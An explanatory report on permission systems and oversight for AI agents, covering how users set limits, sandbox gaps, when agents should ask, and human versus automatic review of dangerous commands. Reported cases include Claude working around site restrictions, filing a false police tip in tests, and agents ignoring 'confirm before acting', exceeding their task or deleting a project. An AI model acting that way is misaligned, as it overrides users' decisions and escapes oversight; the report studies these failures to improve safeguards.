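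Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The closest MANDATE category is bypassing security controls, which survey participants rated as most serious. At a fee or a login page, a person would normally decide whether to pay, ask for access or give up. An agent that finds another way makes that decision for the user, who may not notice because they may see only a finished task.

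An agent can also cause trouble when it meets no obstacle. In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. Fortune reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

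These cases come from tests and from use inside Anthropic, so they don't show how often customers' agents do the same. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Cutting off access limits what the model can reach during those evaluations even if the training doesn't work.

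## How does a user set limits on what an agent may do?

Cutting off an agent's web access suits a company running tests better than someone who needs the agent to use the web. Users often want to allow only part of what an agent could do. For example, the owner of a small firm might give an agent access to its mailbox and bookkeeping folder but tell it to "send the accountant totals only".

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) divides the process of setting such a limit into three steps. The user specifies the limit, the system derives an internal policy from it, and a mechanism enforces the policy while the agent works. The paper uses these steps to compare 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, and ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the model controls a remote browser.

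The review covers limits that individual users can set, because a limit built into a product won't suit every user. For example, a developer could stop an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. That would block a customer of a small travel agency, and it would be too loose for someone who never wants the details shared.

### Stating the limit

Six of the 21 proposals let users write limits in plain language. Such limits are easy to write but can be ambiguous. If a business owner tells an agent to give the accountant "totals only", the agent might send one figure for the year or one for each client, and it is unclear whether it may email the accountant about a meeting. A total can also reveal what the owner meant to hide. If only one person works in the warehouse, the total for warehouse wages is that person's salary.

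Other ways of stating a limit are more precise but can express less:

| Method | What the owner might set | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | "Send the accountant totals only" | Which totals, and whether other messages are allowed |
| Fixed choices | Sending email: always, ask or never | Both the accountant and the totals |
| Structured rules | Allow email to the accountant's address if the only attachment is "totals.xlsx" | What the file and the message contain |
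| Security labels | The ledger is private and outgoing email is public | That totals taken from the ledger may go out |

A system with security labels tracks where information comes from and blocks private data from reaching public places. For example, totals calculated from a private ledger would stay private until someone cleared them for release. Michael and Roesner found that users of such systems can often label their own request but not outside data or tools. Four of the five commercial agents had permission settings, and all four used a fixed set of choices.

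### Turning the limit into a policy

If the user writes a structured rule, the system may be able to use it as written. A limit in plain language must first be translated into a formal rule, usually by a language model. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can type "grant access to calendar for July" and check the resulting formal permission before it takes effect. In some other proposals, the user doesn't state a limit, and a model predicts a policy from the task.

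Models are much better at producing valid policies than correct ones. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested the translation of 714 sentences into access control policies. Without help, 4.5% of the outputs were too malformed to use. Forcing the model to follow a formal grammar raised exact matches only from 44.1% to 44.5%. Exact matching is a strict test, since one wrong detail counts as a failure, but the enforcement software applied even incorrect policies as written. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

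When a model translates written rules into a policy, it can include all the right conditions and still combine them wrongly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) had a model translate an airline's rules ten times, and three of the resulting policies performed as well as a handwritten one. One failure came from a policy that required a recognised reason for every cancellation, which the airline's rules did not. Similarly, "send the accountant totals only" could become "every email to the accountant must contain totals", which would block an email about parking.

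Translating a limit also requires facts that the limit leaves out. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for agents. It found 1,127 rules that a computer could check by observing files or actions, but 73.6% of these depended on knowledge of the project or the current task. For example, "Run the tests before committing" can't be enforced until someone specifies which command runs the tests. The owner's limit likewise depends on knowing which of three addresses belongs to the current accountant.

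Fixed choices also need some interpretation, because the system has to decide which tools each choice covers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model sort tools by what they do, such as sending or deleting, based on their names and descriptions. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rates on ordinary ones may be lower.

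### Enforcing it

Some limits are only instructions, with nothing to enforce them if the model doesn't follow them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Fixed code is more predictable because it compares each action with the policy and gives the same answer every time. For the owner's email, it can check the address and the file name, but it may miss the spreadsheet's second sheet, which lists every transaction. An automatic reviewer, a separate model that checks each proposed action, could detect the second sheet, but it could also miss it or be misled by planted text. The owner could instead answer approval requests personally, but this works only if they look closely enough to find the second sheet.

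How well a limit works also depends on where it is checked. Many systems inspect the agent's tool calls, but a harmless-looking call can start a script that does something forbidden. Zheng and colleagues recorded 114 rule violations by a coding agent, some of them hidden in scripts, and replayed them under different controls. Three systems that checked tool calls detected 34% to 40% of the violations, while ActPlane, which works inside the operating system, detected 77.2%.

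Zheng and colleagues also found that agents complied after 97.7% of detections when ActPlane explained which rule they had broken and how to comply, but after 31.4% when it gave a generic refusal. Because the agent has read the project, ActPlane lets it write detailed rules for itself, but the agent can't weaken rules that someone loaded before it started.

### What the proposals and products lack

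Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed systems for three qualities: little effort for the user, policies with a formal basis, and predictable enforcement. Each quality was present in about half of the systems, but none fully combined all three. *AC4A* came close, but its policies lack a concrete formal definition. It also relies on enforcement code from outside tool providers, and that code may itself use AI. PRUDENTIA had formal policies and predictable enforcement but prompted the user too often.

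Changing or withdrawing a permission later is even harder, and only six proposals clearly let users do it. *AC4A* is one of them, but removing a permission may have no effect if another one covers the same access, and the user has to keep track of these overlaps.

The commercial products handled later changes better, but they tended either to ask for approval constantly or to make decisions without showing the user. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode required permission to do so. Codex had an automatic reviewer that users could switch on, but only for all the tools in a session at once.

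The Claude chatbot let users set a tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". It still created an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected, and the browser's log marked the action as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm, but the setting didn't work as its name implied, and the only stricter setting blocked the tool entirely. Michael and Roesner also found no way within the Claude Cowork app to withdraw an older session's access to a folder.

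According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automatic reviewer became the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps, so many users will now get automatic review unless they choose otherwise.

### Least privilege

A user can limit what an agent may do by giving it only the access its task requires. This is the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. *SkillScope* (2026) quotes their rule that a program should use "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For example, if an agent's task is to email an accountant the totals from a ledger, the ledger's owner could have ordinary accounting software produce the totals, then give the agent only that file and a tool that emails only the accountant.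 The agent couldn't leak the ledger because it couldn't open it, and the limit would depend much less on how the agent interprets "totals".

Organisations usually give people permissions by role, because resetting an employee's access for every task would take too long. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that per-task permissions are practical for agents, because their tasks arrive as text and software can work out the permissions for each one as it is assigned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends tying permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more.

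The software still has to judge what access a task needs, and models often get this wrong. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a test called AuthBench, in which leading models withheld necessary access and granted unnecessary access. Agents also tend to use more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

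Tight limits can also make agents less successful and more expensive to run. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then with limited network access, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. Under the limits, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167.3%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. The agents weren't told about the limits and discovered them only when actions failed, so explaining the restrictions to them might reduce these losses.

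### Sandboxes and the Python rule

A sandbox is a boundary, usually enforced by the operating system, around the files and network addresses that a program can reach. It holds even if the model misunderstands its instructions. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish this boundary, which determines what an agent can access, from approval settings, which determine when it must ask for permission.

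Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and it covers only shell commands, the text commands that an agent gives the operating system. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it. Guidance from the University of Vermont points out that the agent therefore has two ways to reach the same files, and that a control on one doesn't necessarily cover the other. If the owner blocks shell commands from reading the ledger, the agent may still be able to open it with the file-reading tool.

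When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try to run it again outside. In the ordinary manual mode, the user must approve the retry, but according to Anthropic's documentation, no approval is needed if a permission rule already allows the command. A permission rule is a standing instruction to allow a class of actions, forbid it, or ask the user first.

Rules vary greatly in how much they allow. A rule for `npm test` covers a command that runs a project's tests. One for any command starting with `python` allows almost anything the user's own account can do, because Python is an interpreter and runs whatever program it receives. A single line of Python can delete a folder, read a password file or upload the ledger. Forbidding `rm`, the usual delete command, doesn't help, because Python can delete files without it. Even a rule for one particular script offers little protection if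 the agent can edit the script before running it.

### The rules people write

Many users write broad permission rules. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands. It gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow interpreters such as Python, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, though the figures don't show how many of these sessions ran inside a container or other protection. Anthropic published the figures to support its switch to automatic review.

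Rules can also accumulate as a user answers approval requests. A Claude Code request may offer the option "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, choosing this for a shell command saves a rule that applies to every future session in that project, while choosing it for file edits lasts only until the session ends. A user who picks this option for a shell command just to finish one task may therefore be setting a rule that still applies months later.

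People without a software background seem more cautious when they write rules, but they leave most decisions for later. Yan had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its tasks. In one group, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The share of out-of-task actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who had to approve every action, mainly because the group said yes when the assistant asked.

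"Ask" was a reasonable choice given the categories, because the day's tasks required some spending, sending and deleting, and "never" would have stopped necessary work. No task required reading private information, and ten of the 16 "never" rules applied to that category. A finer rule, such as one that allowed email only to the accountant, might have let people decide more in advance, but Yan didn't test one.

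### What 290 reports of file damage show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Like complaints on Reddit, they show how agents misuse files but not how often this happens.

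Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, so nobody reviewed them. In 31, the approval request didn't make the command's effects clear. The model contributed to 168 reports and the harness to 218. Many reports were counted under more than one cause.

The harness failures show how limits can go unenforced. In 77 reports, a restriction on the built-in file tools didn't apply to shell commands, the problem the University of Vermont warned about. In another 52, filters checked a command's wording instead of its effect. Plain-language limits also failed. Models didn't follow instructions in 38 reports, and in 28 the instructions had dropped out of the model's context during a long session.

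Strict limits sometimes led users to remove them. One person turned off delete protection in Cursor, a coding tool, so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues conclude that people can't foresee everything an agent will need, and they built a file system called YoloFS that requires less foresight. It holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them, and interrupts the user during the work only to ask about sensitive access. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. This works for files on the user's machine, but it can't recall a sent email.

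### How practitioners decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear bounds. Two-thirds were less willing if a request didn't fit the task. More than half would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%).

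A permissive setting can undercut what people say they would allow or refuse. Coding agents usually run with the user's own privileges. Someone who would refuse a request to read a password file may have a rule that allows Python commands, which lets the agent read the file without asking. About half of the respondents set constraints before the agent starts, and 56.1% wanted finer controls.

Better access controls would not solve every problem the interviewees described. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent also changed other projects. It had stayed within its permissions but exceeded the task. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests during a debugging session, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent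 with the refusals.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that users who refuse an action should be able to choose between blocking only that action and ruling out the whole approach. Without that choice, a user might refuse to let an agent send an email with a ledger attached, and the agent might then paste the same figures into the message.

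## When should an agent stop and ask?

Permission rules leave many decisions for later. People in Yan's experiment set most of their rules to "ask", so an agent following these rules has to keep interrupting its user. Each interruption takes time and attention, but an agent that doesn't ask may do something the user would have refused. Mittal and colleagues collected complaints about both problems. Researchers have tried to calculate when a question is worth the interruption, while companies mostly rely on lists of risky actions.

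### One action

The calculation goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the chance that the user wanted to make an appointment or look at the calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

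Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose first that the program can only act or do nothing. Compared with doing nothing, an action the user wants brings a gain B, and an unwanted one brings a loss L. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, acting is better when pB > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (B + L). If the loss from an unwanted action is nine times the gain from a wanted one, the program should act only when it is more than 90% sure the user wants the action.

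Asking is usually a little worse than acting if the user wants the action, because they have to answer first, and much better if they don't. This produces two thresholds for how likely the user is to want the action. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, acted above the upper one and asked in between. The thresholds could also change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for opening one should be higher then. A user in a hurry loses more when the program does nothing, so the threshold for acting should be lower.

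An AI agent usually has an instruction already, and its choice is often just between acting and asking. Suppose it is about to buy a non-refundable plane ticket for $500. Let p be the chance that the user wants this ticket, c the loss if they don't, q the cost of a question in time and annoyance, and d the share of unwanted actions that the user would catch if asked. Buying without asking has an expected loss of (1 − p)c. Asking costs q and still leaves an expected loss of (1 − d)(1 − p)c, because the user will approve some unwanted tickets by mistake. Asking is therefore better when

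d(1 − p)c > q

If an agent has a 99% chance of buying the tickets the user wants (p = 0.99) and unwanted tickets cost $500 (c), mistakes cost an average of $5 per purchase. Asking a user who catches every mistake is therefore worth up to $5. Asking a user who catches 13.6% of them, the detection rate in one experiment on dangerous agent actions, is worth up to $0.68. If an interruption takes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the agent should ask the first user but not the second.

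The second user still loses an average of $5 per purchase if the agent never asks, and $4.32 plus the cost of the interruption if it always asks, so more questions will hardly help them. A refundable fare would help because it lowers c, and a request that makes mistakes easier to spot would help because it raises d.

The formula is a simplification. It assumes that users never refuse a ticket they wanted and that nothing changes while the agent waits for an answer, although fares can rise in that time. It also treats each question separately, but people may develop approval fatigue, a decline in attention from answering many requests, most of them harmless. One more question today can therefore lower d for all the questions after it. Many losses also have no obvious price, such as the harm from sending a client a tactless email.

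The hardest number to estimate is p. An agent that estimates p itself will fail to ask whenever it is wrongly confident. The agents in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* tended to act on unclear instructions, and applying this formula to their own guesses would not have made them safer.

Horvitz also recommended doing less when unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting from a message, it displayed the most relevant day, week or month and let the user continue. An AI agent can likewise save an email as a draft or put a ticket in the basket without paying. This is often better than asking or finishing the task, because the user gets most of the benefit and a wrong guess does little harm.

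### Checks during a long task

A job of thirty steps is harder to analyse than a single purchase, because one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied when to bring the user back in during such a job. They began by watching eight people use existing agents for five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. On the first task they had the participants check every step, and on the other four only at the end. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One complained that the agent had wasted its time producing something far from what they wanted, when an earlier stop would have let them explain. But checking every step had little appeal either, and another participant said they would rather do the job themselves.

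Most participants handled errors by first checking whether the final screen matched what they expected. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. In one case, the agent's activity list showed a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. Participants then corrected the agent, and it redid the work from that point. They reached the correction step in 33 of the 40 trials.

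Unlike approval requests, these checks come after one or more steps that the agent has already carried out.

Their mathematical model chooses the checks that minimise the expected time needed to finish a task correctly. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m − 1)]

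The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. V(j) is the expected time from step j onwards if the user makes all later checks at the best points, so it is the smallest value of T(j, k) over all possible next checks k. The user spends time confirming at each check. If there is no error, only the rest of the task remains. If the first error was at step m, the user inspects each step up to m and explains the mistake, and the agent repeats steps m to j. The user can then rely only on the steps before m, so the remaining time is V(m − 1). A computer can solve this by starting at the last step, where there is always a check, and working backwards.

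The model depends on several assumptions:

- Every result is clearly right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well enough to skip steps when looking for an error.
- After one wrong step, everything that follows counts as wrong until the agent redoes it.
- Once the user has verified a step, all the earlier ones count as correct.
- A user who inspects a wrong step always recognises the error.

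The eight participants didn't always fit these assumptions. When an agent picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, it was hard to call the choice wrong. In five of the 40 trials, people failed to identify an error. In three of these, all in the cooking game Overcooked, they overlooked the original mistake because the agent kept going and they expected it to correct itself. The last assumption is equivalent to setting d to 1 in the formula for a single action.

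### A two-step example

A task with two steps shows the trade-off. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, and confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Zhou and colleagues leave out correction time when they compute the best schedule of checks, because the user has to correct the same errors under any schedule. The agent's first attempt at the steps doesn't count either, because it always takes the same amount of time.

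Suppose the user checks after each step. For one step, the expected time L consists of one confirmation and, with probability 1 − p, one inspection, one redo and a fresh start on that step:

L = 1 + (1 − p)(2 + L), which gives L = (3 − 2p)/p

The two steps are alike, so the whole task takes twice as long, or (6 − 4p)/p.

Now suppose the user checks only at the end. If the first step was wrong, the user inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and they are back at the start. If only the second step was wrong, the user inspects two steps and the agent redoes one, which leaves a single step to verify. The expected time E is therefore

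E = 1 + (1 − p)(3 + E) + p(1 − p)(3 + L), which gives E = (7 − 5p − p²)/p

With a fairly reliable agent, at p = 0.8, checking each step takes 3.5 units and checking only at the end takes 2.95. With an unreliable one, at p = 0.5, checking each step is faster, taking 8 units instead of 8.5. The two schedules take the same time when p is about 0.618.

That break-even point depends on the costs. If a redo takes ten units and everything else stays the same, then at p = 0.8, checking each step takes 8 units and checking at the end takes 9.7. A user should therefore check a slow agent more often than a fast one that makes the same number of mistakes.

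Zhou and colleagues found similar patterns when they simulated an image-editing job with 16 steps. When each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly as the success rate rose above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained. When they made four middle steps less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around those steps.

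### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised an agent on three kinds of task: filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing Overcooked. They did each kind twice, once with checks at the scheduled points and once with a single check at the end. The agent was a simulation with fixed timings and scripted errors, so both versions of a task contained an error at the same point. Each person also did one task without an error, so they wouldn't expect one every time.

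Checks along the way reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from about 265 seconds to 229. The reduction was 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for Overcooked and 7.46% for image editing. It depended heavily on where the error was. The checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early, made almost no difference when it came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the extra checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because people had fewer steps to think about. Only a minority felt that the checks disrupted their work, but each session lasted only about 15 minutes, too short to show whether people would tire of them.

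The time saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The paired tasks all contained errors, and on a task without errors, extra checks only take up time. The participants also waited while the agent worked, which made up 78% of the total time. Someone who goes to a meeting while the agent works wouldn't care much about that time, and might come back to find that the agent had stopped at the second step to wait for a check.

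The simulated agent's success rates, between 87.5% and 93% per step, came from trials with older agents. At those rates, it would make an error in about two-thirds of the tasks. Newer agents that make fewer mistakes would need fewer checks for the same work. But people also give them longer jobs, and an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete only about 37% of hundred-step jobs without a mistake.

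A more serious limitation is that the model accounts for time but not harm. In the model, a badly cropped photo and an email to the wrong person are equally bad if the agent can repeat either step in ten seconds, even though repeating the step doesn't unsend the email. Zhou and colleagues suggest including money and risk as well as time, and requiring checks for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems. Such a check would have to come before the action, as an approval request does.

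### Rules based on risk

Companies that sell agents have generally based their rules for when an agent should ask on the harm an action could do. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes such rules for Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025. OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much they could hurt the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result. Depending on the risk, Operator asked for approval, required the user to watch, or refused. It also handed the browser to the user to enter passwords and payment details, which OpenAI called takeover mode.

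| Measure | When it applied | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Entering passwords or payment details | Type them in personally, while Operator took no screenshots |
| Confirmation | Placing an order, sending an email, deleting a calendar event | Approve or refuse the action |
| Watch mode | Sensitive websites, such as email services | Stay active on the page, or Operator would pause |
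| Refusal | Banking transactions, stock trades, decisions about job applicants | Do the task without Operator |

These rules depend mainly on c, the loss from an unwanted action in the single-action formula, and little on p. That makes sense if nobody trusts the agent's estimate of what the user wants. Refusal makes sense when c is so large that the mistakes a user would approve by accident are too harmful to accept, such as a bank transfer to the wrong person.

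OpenAI first tested the underlying model without these safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled ordinary use. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which the user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious. The model sent an email to the wrong recipient, twice removed labels from many emails at once, ordered the wrong food, and set a medication reminder for the wrong date. A rule that covers only payments and messages would miss the reminder, which was probably the most dangerous of the five.

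On a set of 607 tasks, Operator with the safeguards asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. In a separate test, it refused 94% of the tasks it was supposed to refuse. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. That is close to the 92% of cases in which Operator asked, so OpenAI seems to assume that users catch nearly every mistake when asked. If users caught only 13.6% of the mistakes they were asked about, confirmations would stop about 12.5% of mistakes (0.92 × 0.136).

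The 92% figure also doesn't measure how often Operator asked needlessly. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, and its users would soon stop reading the requests.

Watch mode has a similar weakness. Operator could detect that someone had left the page, but a person can keep the page open and occasionally move the mouse without following what the agent does. Bainbridge's point that it is hard to keep watching a quiet display applies here too.

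### What later products do

OpenAI kept most of this arrangement when it replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. In tests reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the new agent asked before 91% of the actions that required confirmation, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. It did better on the actions that matter most, asking before every financial transaction, every change to who could access a document, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. But it was worse at refusing high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, turning down 89% of them compared with 98% for the later version of Operator.

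By July 2026, the rules had become easier to change. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains its models to follow a general policy for high-risk actions, plus a confirmation policy that each developer can write. OpenAI can tighten the general policy quickly if it discovers a problem, and a developer can make an accounting agent ask more often than a shopping agent. The three GPT-5.6 models scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on confirming financial transactions and high-stakes messages, and 0.93 or 0.94 on other confirmations. Their predecessors scored almost the same. But unlike a block in the harness, a written policy works only if the model recognises that it applies.

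A developer who writes such a policy also has to decide how to define risky actions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. A rule based on the kind of input, such as "ask before running commands but not before clicking", would allow that click. A rule based on effects, such as "ask before deleting anything", covers both commands and clicks, but applying it requires working out what each button does. Chen and colleagues also note that a screen can change between the time an agent checks it and the time it acts. A user who approves a $480 fare may therefore pay $530 unless the agent checks the price again after the approval.

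Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic browsing and office tests. By the formula, a higher p makes asking about a given action less valuable, but asking about expensive actions can still be worthwhile. If p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, a question about a $500 ticket is worth at most $0.50, but one about a $50,000 payment is still worth up to $50.

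### Asking what the user wants

The rules above are mostly about permission. Pochampally's other reason to ask is that the agent is missing a fact, in which case it should ask a clarifying question such as "Which airport do you prefer?"

The same calculation applies, but d is now the chance that the user's answer prevents a wrong choice. If the agent has a 30% chance of picking the wrong airport and the mistake would cost the traveller $60 in taxi fares, a question is worth up to $18. People can probably answer such questions more reliably than they can spot an error in a proposed action, because they usually know which airport they want. If the answer wouldn't change the booking, the question is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is.

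According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions. It is meant to fill routine gaps by itself and ask when the answer could change the result. This could reduce the guessing that *AM-Bench* and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* found, but the guide gives no figures on how often the model asks or whether its questions are useful.

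The guide also notes that the change could annoy users, because the model may stop when they expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. It offers instructions that developers can add to make the model ask less. One tells the model to treat phrases such as "can you..." as requests to do the work. Another says the model doesn't need permission for reversible tasks, for work that only reads information, or for anything the user has already authorised or strongly implied. Users may not know that a developer has made the model more likely to act without asking.

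OpenAI also recommends that the agent finish all the work it is already allowed to do before it asks, so that the user can approve a concrete result. For an email, this means asking the user to approve the finished text, as the students in *Assistant or Actor?* wanted. But under the exception for authorised work, an agent could reasonably treat the students' original instruction as permission to skip this approval.

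Clarifying questions should usually come earlier than requests for approval. Zhou and colleagues found that early errors wasted the most time, and they suggest that many of these come from goals the user didn't explain well. They recommend letting the user review a plan before the work starts. If an agent plans the flights, hotel and meetings around the wrong airport and only then asks, most of that work is wasted. How much this matters depends on how long the work takes to redo. An agent that needs an hour to rebuild the itinerary should ask about the airport first, but one that needs twenty seconds may as well show the traveller a complete draft, as long as it hasn't bought anything.

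An agent can sometimes keep working while it waits for an answer. GPT-6 Astra tends to ask questions while it continues with the task, and developers can let users send corrections before it has finished. The agent could ask about the airport and meanwhile look for hotels near the conference, since their location doesn't depend on the answer. This wastes less time, but the question still takes the user's attention. The agent also needs to know what to do if no answer comes. LookOut waited for a while, longer if the user seemed likely to want its help, and then withdrew without acting. For a purchase, not acting is still the safer default, because a traveller who hasn't replied about the airport hasn't agreed to a ticket from either one.

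## Do people catch dangerous actions, and does an automatic reviewer do better?

An approval request protects users only if they refuse harmful actions. The 13.6% detection rate in the plane ticket example comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

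### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

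Of the 1,053 commands, testers refused 143 and the automatic reviewer blocked 937. Anthropic reports that the reviewer alone stopped 800 and people alone stopped 6. Subtraction gives 137 that both stopped (143 − 6) and 110 that neither stopped (1,053 − 800 − 6 − 137).

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
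| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 143 for the person alone and 937 (89.0%) for the reviewer alone. The person would therefore have added only six commands to the reviewer's total.

People and the automatic reviewer tended to miss the same commands, so using both helps less than it would if they missed different ones. People refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked and 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, instead of 6.

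The total of 943 is based on the assumption that people would give the same answers with a reviewer running. They might be less careful because they know the reviewer is there, or more careful because they see fewer requests. The experiment didn't test either.

### Why people approve dangerous commands

Approval fatigue partly explains why testers missed dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed the same. People who reached 50 requests may also have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking faster. But even early in a session, testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so fatigue can't be the main cause. Some testers may not have understood what the command would do, or may not have cared much about files that weren't theirs.

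In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. The approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because dangerous requests are rare. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. An automatic reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven.

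If those seven were the only dangerous requests among the 720, a person who caught all of them would approve 99.0% of requests, and a person who caught only one would approve 99.9%. The approval rate would therefore be a poor measure of how well people catch dangerous requests. The tester experiment is more informative because Anthropic knew which requests were dangerous.

People may also become less attentive because dangerous requests are rare. Someone who has answered a hundred harmless requests has learned that reading them rarely makes a difference, much like Bainbridge's operators watching a display on which little happens.

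Users are far less accepting of plans, and reject 39% of those that Claude Code presents. Plans are usually easier to read than shell commands, come up less often, and contain choices that users are likely to have opinions about. Rejecting a plan is also a normal part of the work, since the option is "No, keep planning" and the user can then say what to change. The 39% therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one, because many of the rejections may be about taste or approach.

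### How automatic review works

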